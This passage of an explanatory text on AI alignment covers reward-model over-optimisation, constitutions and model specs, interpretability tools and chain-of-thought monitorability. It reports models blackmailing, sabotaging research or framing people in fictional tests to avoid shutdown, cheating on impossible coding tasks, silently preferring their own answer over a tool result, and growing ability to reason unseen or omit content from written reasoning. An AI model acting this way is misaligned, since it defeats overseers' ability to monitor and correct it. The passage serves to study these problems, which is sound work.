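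Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one by proving a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)})

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much true rewards vary between answers, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a typical request. If *p* is 1% and there are 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3, so raising K above 5.3 can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 7.6 and the maximum gain by only about 20%. The limit applies to any possible way of using the comparisons.

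The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, which they aren't in practice. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They also report that other researchers have reduced over-optimisation by combining several reward models or by giving less weight to uncertain scores. Neither remedy guarantees safety, because a proof they cite shows that, apart from trivial cases, a proxy is impossible to exploit only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. In all these experiments except the summarisation work, a gold model stood in for people, so the curves don't account for its errors about human judgement.

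### Training from written principles

A reward model learns values from thousands of judgements, and nobody can read those values as a list. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed starting from a written list of principles. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the researchers fitted the reward model to these comparisons instead of people's judgements about harm. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

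The rest of the process is the same as before, including the risk of over-optimisation, but people can read the principles and argue about them. TDWI (2026), an organisation for data professionals, considers this legibility a safety property in itself, but notes that it does not settle whose values should go in the document or whether the model follows it.

Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is much longer and covers character as well as conduct. It describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read. The company calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says all other training should be consistent with it, but adds that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

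OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version opened with the aims of deploying models that empower people, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI's own "license to operate". In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command determines which instructions take precedence when they conflict. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. In its announcement, OpenAI said that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation.

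The revision also limits that judgement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret sending it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. This directly addresses the gap between what people choose and what they would endorse on reflection, by deferring to what they choose.

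Mowshowitz finds the new document close to the old one in practice and still mainly a set of rules, whereas Anthropic's emphasises character. He objects to the removal of instructions to be curious and to love humanity, which he doesn't consider matters of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. This matters for training because a model inferring a principle from examples learns least from those where every plausible reading of the principle gives the same answer.

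### Does the training generalise?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. No developer can write an example for every situation, so the value of a written principle depends on whether a model applies it in situations unlike the ones it was trained on. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models do this.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down, a failure that Anthropic had reported the year before. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three such tests, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes.

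| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing a dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

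The result in the second row is surprisingly poor, since every example showed the right behaviour in nearly the same situation. Choosing the examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for human feedback worked even less well, apparently because that model's scores were unreliable in such situations. The fifth row is the best evidence of generalisation, because in those conversations the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. The last row shows that the quality of the advice mattered more than its subject.

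Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats. In their view, when Claude had to act through software tools, it fell back on what its pre-training text, including much science fiction, had taught it about AIs. Consistent with this, it behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They then trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the tests. With a large set of these, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in smaller models the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

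A model can do well on such tests and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved more when Lindsey's team suppressed its awareness of being tested. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and even Opus 4.5 did so. This finding is harder to interpret, but a model can evidently learn what the document says about Claude without fully applying it to itself.

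In OpenAI's study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model towards fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote difficult conversations in twelve fields, along with criteria for a good response to each conversation. These conversations replaced 5% of the usual training data, and a comparison model was trained without them using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

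In a stricter version, the extra 5% concerned only health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one set of programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the original conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. Scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, which is good evidence that the criteria, not the subject matter, made the difference.

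They also tried to undo the training. When instructed to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the new model's fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. The new model also held up better after further training on harmful medical advice. This second result is weaker evidence because the model they compared it with had received no reinforcement learning, and any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

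Both studies support the same conclusion, and the changes of subject and format make it unlikely that the models merely memorised answers. But the researchers judged the models by what they wrote and did, so a model that had adopted the principles could score about the same as one that had only learned when to display them.

### What people supply and what the developer decides

Accounts of "learning human values" often combine evidence about people with choices that the developer has made. Separating them shows how much of each method is value learning in the strict sense:

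| Method | Inferred from people | Decided by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Which answers the raters prefer | Who the raters are, what they should look for, how strong the penalty is |
| Written principles | What the words mean, learned from human writing | Which principles to include and which take priority |
| Following a user's intent | What this user wants, from their request and its context | Which instructions the user may give |

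The developer's role is easy to miss in the first row. In one of the 2017 robotics tasks, human feedback worked better than comparisons generated from the true reward function, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had told the contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright. InstructGPT's raters likewise put helpfulness first because OpenAI told them to.

Written principles make the developer's choices visible, but the model still has to interpret them. A word like "care" can't be reduced to a rule, and the model's understanding of it comes from the human text in pre-training. The Model Spec's new section on context adds a third inference, in which the model uses conversations and memories to work out what a particular person intends. An email assistant that follows the Spec has therefore learned from many writers what "harm" means and from one user how important clinic notices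 are. OpenAI has decided what happens if the two conflict.

### Preferences as the target

Some philosophers and computer scientists think preferences are the wrong target, however well a system learns them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach. It assumes that preferences represent human values well enough, that rational people act to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and that an AI system is aligned if it serves those preferences.

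Their first objection is that a ranking loses the content of a value. Someone who wants to be a dependable parent ranks the school's message above the newsletter, but also has an idea of what dependability requires and can apply it to situations they have never ranked. Two values may also be incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures both. A person choosing between helping a sick relative and keeping a promise to a friend may find neither option better, yet not regard them as equal. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this judgment. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare, but excluded those pairs from the data.

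The second objection concerns rationality. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, requires a person to rank every pair of options, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational person doesn't have to. The theory also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences, such as wanting help writing to a colleague, from unacceptable ones, such as wanting help humiliating a colleague.

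They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, as people expect of a doctor or a secretary, and that everyone affected should help agree on those standards. A good secretary, for example, considers what the employer wants but won't forge a signature for them.

Defenders of preferences can reply that the critics define the word too narrowly. Russell uses it for everything a person cares about in how the future turns out, including fairness and keeping promises. On this view, comparisons of short answers are poor evidence about preferences, and the remedy is better evidence. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about lost content, but it doesn't resolve incommensurability, because even a preference over whole futures has to rank them.

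Developers have already partly adopted the critics' position. Both the constitution and the Model Spec describe how an assistant ought to act in its role, and neither tells it simply to satisfy whoever is asking. But companies wrote these standards without negotiating them with the people affected. OpenAI has consulted the public to some extent. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared outside views with the Spec to find gaps, although OpenAI still decided what to do about them.

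Disagreement between people is a problem for both methods. Suppose 60% of raters prefer brief answers and 40% prefer full ones. The Bradley–Terry formula scores brief answers higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4, exactly as it would for one person who chose them 60% of the time. If the starting model gives both kinds equally often and λ is 0.1, the optimised policy then gives brief answers 98% of the time. The result would be the same even if the minority had far more at stake, since a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to anyone.

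Users who disagree about how long an answer should be can each choose for themselves, and OpenAI's Model Spec lets users change many of its defaults. This works less well when the disagreement is about how to treat somebody else. An assistant can learn how blunt its user likes to be in email, but the people who receive those emails can't change the settings. Under the Spec, the model should consider the people affected, so OpenAI again decides, through the Spec, how much their interests count.

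## Reading the internals of a neural network

When researchers can't distinguish two models by their behaviour, they can compare the models' parameters and activations. They have several tools for this, all of which can produce convincing but incorrect descriptions.

Most of the tools work on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. One part of a layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Another part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. Researchers usually mean the MLP's units when they talk about a language model's neurons. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary.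 These scores determine which token the model is likely to write next.

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can also be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature such as "the sender is a known contact" may correspond to a direction in that space. To measure how strongly the feature is present, a researcher multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products.

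### Linear probes

A linear probe is a direction fitted to labelled examples. For the email assistant, an engineer could collect 1,000 emails, label each by whether the sender is in the person's contacts, and save the activations from one layer. A program then finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best predict the labels from the activation *h*:

P(known contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

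With three numbers instead of thousands, an activation of (2, 1, −1) and weights of (1, −0.5, 0.5) give a weighted sum of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. If *b* is 0, the probe outputs a probability of 73%.

Probes take little enough computation to run on every email, but each one has to be trained on a property that someone thought to label. A probe may also learn to detect something that merely accompanies the label. If the person's contacts all write informally, a probe meant to detect emails from contacts may have learned to detect informal writing, and the engineer would have to test it on formal emails from contacts to find out. Passing this test still wouldn't show that the assistant uses the information, because networks can carry information that doesn't affect a particular decision.

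### Activation patching

An engineer can test whether an email assistant uses the information in an activation by replacing that activation. Suppose the assistant keeps a clinic's notice when it comes from a known address but archives the same notice when it comes from a new one. The engineer runs the assistant on both versions and saves the activations from the first. The engineer then reruns the assistant on the second version, replacing one activation with its counterpart from the first run.

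If the score for "keep" minus the score for "archive" is 3 for the known address, −2 for the new one, and 2 after the replacement, the patch has restored (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 80% of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the sender's address affects the decision. Researchers can also remove a direction from the activations (ablation) or add one (steering).

Patching can miss a part that matters, because another part may carry the same information or compensate for the change. It can also exaggerate a part's importance, because a patched network may contain a combination of activations that never occurs in ordinary use. The result applies to this pair of emails, and the assistant may reach other decisions through a different mechanism.

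### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes and patching both require a researcher to know what to look for. To find features they hadn't thought of, researchers first looked at single neurons, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous of these, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that unrelated concepts share neurons because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but when *n* is large it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept gets one of these directions, measuring one concept picks up interference from the others, but the interference stays small as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Under this explanation, a neuron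 responds to both cats and cars only because the network has too few neurons to give each concept its own, so a list of what the neuron responds to reveals little about the computation.

Sparse autoencoders are a way to undo the packing. They take in an activation and return a short list of features with their strengths. An encoder estimates the strengths *f*, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions *d*, each of length 1. Training minimises:

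loss = ‖*h* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)‖² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The strengths can't be negative.

Take an activation with only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and a dictionary of three features:

- *d*₁ = (1, 0), "mentions a clinic"
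- *d*₂ = (0, 1), "asks the reader to do something"
- *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8), "appointment notice"

Strengths of 1.2 for the first feature and 1.6 for the second rebuild the activation exactly, and so does a strength of 2 for the third feature, "appointment notice", alone. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the single feature, so "appointment notice" gives the lower loss. The loss is lowest at a strength of 1.95, because reducing the strength from 2 to 1.95 lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. The autoencoder therefore underestimates how strongly the feature is present.

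A more serious problem is that the assistant's later layers may use "mentions a clinic" and "asks the reader to do something" separately. The shortest description of an activation may not be the one the network uses, just as the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not be the right one. Someone also has to name each feature, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept that matters.

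In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes that used the autoencoder's features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse than probes on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

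That test favoured probes because the researchers already had labels for the concept. It did not test whether sparse autoencoders help to find concepts that nobody has thought to label, which is what they were originally built to do.

### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original circuits research and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence came from a circuit he and Olah found in 2019, where a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network had stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second example.

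He blames InceptionV1's unreadable last layer on its architecture. He trained networks of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car where the larger ones had several, but their neurons didn't combine unrelated concepts.

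For language models, his best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

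He thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that come to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact numbers, which depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools also make mistakes. His own used only the preceding text, so it missed that this neuron often activates when the word "boat" is about to come. He included a single score partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

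Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), supports him. It finds that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely, and fire predictably. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token, about 8%, raised prediction loss by just 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons still grew, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. It does mean that understanding every neuron might still leave a person with too many to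 follow at once.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the model recalls who wrote one of the Gospels or the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The inputs alone seem unrelated, but the neuron's effect is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact.

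The dispute may arise partly because people have different parts of the network in mind. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs more compression because every layer shares it, and she argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, researchers can study neurons directly but will still need help separating the concepts in the residual stream, where most probes and autoencoders operate.

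### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. Each graph covers one prompt and one completion, with arrows between the features that contributed to that completion. A program estimates each arrow's strength from the gradient, which is how much a small change in one feature would change the next. If a feature has an activation of 3 and raising it by 1 would raise an answer's score by 0.5, the program estimates that the feature contributed about 1.5 (3 × 0.5) to the score.

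*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used such a graph to study a strange mistake by Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", computed while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result. The model had used the answer it worked out in advance.

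The calculation behind the arrows in an attribution graph is exact only for small changes. If either of two features would be enough to produce an answer, slightly weakening one changes nothing, so the graph may show that feature as contributing almost nothing. Gaps and errors in the features researchers use to build a graph also carry over to it, and each graph explains only one completion.

### The Jacobian lens

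In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. This tool takes an activation from a middle layer and returns a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, and it needs no labels or learned dictionary.

If a researcher slightly changes an activation at layer ℓ, the change passes through the later layers and alters the final activations at that token and the ones after it. The Jacobian is the table of how much each final number changes for a small change in each earlier number. Anthropic's researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

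J(ℓ) = average of [ ∂*h*_final(*t′*) / ∂*h*_ℓ(*t*) ], over prompts and positions with *t′* ≥ *t*

To read an activation, a program multiplies it by J(ℓ), rescales the result and applies the matrix that normally turns final activations into token scores. Averaging J(ℓ) over texts separates the model's general tendency to mention a concept from what it is doing in one text. An older tool, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J(ℓ). It captures much of the same structure but works less well in earlier layers.

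For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returned "spider" at the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping intermediate concepts this way produced the corresponding answer in 70% of 50 similar prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens returned 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

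The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that a program can build from a small number of the lens's directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the activations' variance, depending on the layer. For the activation pattern of a single concept, the median share was only 6% to 7%. To see how much this small part matters, they split concepts into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped each part separately:

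| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the model's top five reports | Answer changed in two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

When the researchers held the J-space part fixed and swapped the remainder, the 28% fell to 6%. The J-space part, though small, therefore accounts for most of the effect on reports and on this kind of reasoning. The researchers compare it to the global workspace, a theory of how information becomes available for conscious report in the brain, but take no position on whether models have experiences. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a separate compartment, because the lens has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, and together these directions may span the whole stream.

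Much of what a model does bypasses this workspace. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, it wrapped lines at the right width, but numbers for the width appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked about it.

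The lens is better suited to finding what a model is deliberating about than what it does automatically, which limits its use for finding learned goals. For example, an email assistant might archive messages from strangers out of a trained habit without "stranger" appearing in the lens, or the word might appear but have no effect on the decision.

The lens also works poorly for concepts that don't correspond to a single token, although the researchers are working on extensions. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swapping countries worked well, but swapping small numbers often failed. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Shone and Dunlap used the same lens to interpret what neurons write, so their figure of 1% may miss concepts that have no single word.

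### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders return whole paragraphs instead of single words. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic explains that nobody can grade the description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the description is judged by how well the reconstruction matches the original activation.

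Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

Both models begin as copies of the model under study. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers trained it to summarise the text that led to the activation, which brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation well, with a KL penalty to keep the language natural. The finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

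This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even meaningful to a person. The two models could develop a private code in which word order or the choice of synonyms carries the information. The researchers tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

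The autoencoder's false claims are a bigger problem. Its output for a text about Korean historical records falsely stated that the text referred to a particular chronicle. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model suspects or intends, which could be false for the same reasons.

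It has nevertheless led researchers to the real causes of a model's behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers looked for faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language.

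### Written reasoning

Most recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by researchers from several laboratories and companies, called this a "unique opportunity" for safety but warned that it might be fragile. The paper recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect the ability to monitor this reasoning.

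A model's written reasoning is informative mainly because the model uses it to compute the answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result in later steps. A model that can do more steps internally depends less on writing them down, so its text may leave out the steps that determined the answer.

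In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report on the tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

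凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

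*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate test on a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the tasks Astra has a 50% chance of completing without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

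In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI separate a model's ability to reason without writing from its control over what it writes. The ability to reason without writing improves with some changes of architecture and as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 8 means it is as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the written reasoning. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated the lack of such control as a reassuring limitation.

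Developers aim for lower perplexity in pre-training, so they can't easily avoid this cause of the decline. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both of their measures are imperfect, since a model may write out its reasoning even when it could solve the problem without doing so, and may have no reason to hide a thought even when it can.

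Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability their models are losing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. In three test models, the extra training made reasoning easier to monitor after other training had made that reasoning less informative. But reasoning can predict an answer without containing what caused it, and the extra training isn't designed to reduce what a model can work out without writing it down.

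### Testing whether a reading is faithful

A reading of the internals should predict something the researcher hasn't yet seen. If a direction stands for "known contact", it should be active on a new email from an old friend but not on one from a stranger who writes like a friend. Tigges and colleagues test descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons will fire on other text. The prediction also has to be better than one made from a simpler source, such as the text the model was given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all their tests of what the descriptions reveal. Those tests can show that the descriptions improve with training, but not that anyone needs the activations to learn the same things.

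There may be no correct answer to check a description of a model's belief against. The researchers therefore changed the scenario in ways that should make a model more or less likely to believe it was being tested, such as by making it more realistic. The descriptions mentioned tests more or less often, as predicted.

Interventions provide stronger evidence, but they need controls. In the experiments on the J-space, the researchers gave each part of a concept the same magnitude before swapping it, so that differences in size wouldn't distort the comparison. They also tested whether the "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8". If it did, swapping "spider" for "ant" would take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out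 the answer.

An intervention can work for a reason other than the one proposed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", turned the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time, but the edit might only have made it more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. In their second experiment, the model learned from its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. This experiment was better designed because the edited text named no odd number for the model to repeat.

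Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods could have failed in different ways. For the rigged tool, the written descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had returned to an answer it worked out earlier, and an attribution graph showed the same thing. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the conflicting answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. But both methods start from the same model's activations, so they could share an error. The descriptions also led the researchers to look for the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. That data is more independent evidence, because the researchers could read it directly.

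All these tests are better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. An engineer who finds a direction for "known contact", predicts its response to new emails, and reverses the assistant's decisions by changing it has good reason to believe the assistant uses it. An engineer who searches for a hidden goal and finds nothing has much weaker evidence that there is none, because the dictionary may have no feature for that goal, the lens may have no single word for it, or it may be in the 20% to 40% of the variance that the written descriptions miss.

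## Inspecting a learned reward model

A separate reward model is easier to examine than a policy. An engineer searching a policy for a hidden goal doesn't know where to look, or whether there is one. The reward model contains the system's estimate of what people want, outputs a single number for each input, and can be studied before it is used to train a policy.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, gave two reasons for inspecting the reward as well as the policy. The first is that goals are often simpler than the means of reaching them. A visitor to a strange city can't predict which turns a friend will take to the airport, but can predict that the friend will get there. Michaud and colleagues expected this difference to grow as systems become more capable. The second is that when a policy fails, its behaviour often doesn't show whether the reward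 was wrong or the training failed to maximise it.

### Right scores for the wrong reasons

Michaud and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They trained reward networks on the true rewards from simple games. Some of the networks learned the wrong rule, even though true rewards are much better evidence than human judgements.

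In one game, an agent had to reach a goal square in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network received pictures from before and after each move. Michaud and colleagues measured how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's output, and found that the picture from before the move, which shows where the goal is, hardly mattered. They guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever it could see no goal, since an agent standing on the goal hides it.

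They tested this with pictures that never occur in the game. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward of about 1. When they added a second goal and the agent reached one of the two, the network gave about 0. With many goals, it gave a large negative reward. As in the maze with red doors, the two rules agreed on all the training data.

The wrong rule did surprisingly little harm. In a new version of the game with two goals, a policy trained on the network's scores did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The scores were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored about 0 and everything else slightly less. An object that erased all the goals would be much more dangerous, because the policy would learn to head for it.

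In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, which changes at the same moment as the reward. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, and the network relied on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest network's output noisy, but a policy trained on that output performed somewhat comparably. The method revealed the shortcut but couldn't be used to predict whether it would affect behaviour.

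Shaping causes a similar problem for anyone reading a reward function, because it can change every number without changing the best policy. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore converted learned rewards into simpler equivalents before displaying them, and found that this often made the rewards much easier to understand. In the courier example, the conversion could move the reward from opening the message back to collecting the parcel.

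### Measuring the distance between two rewards

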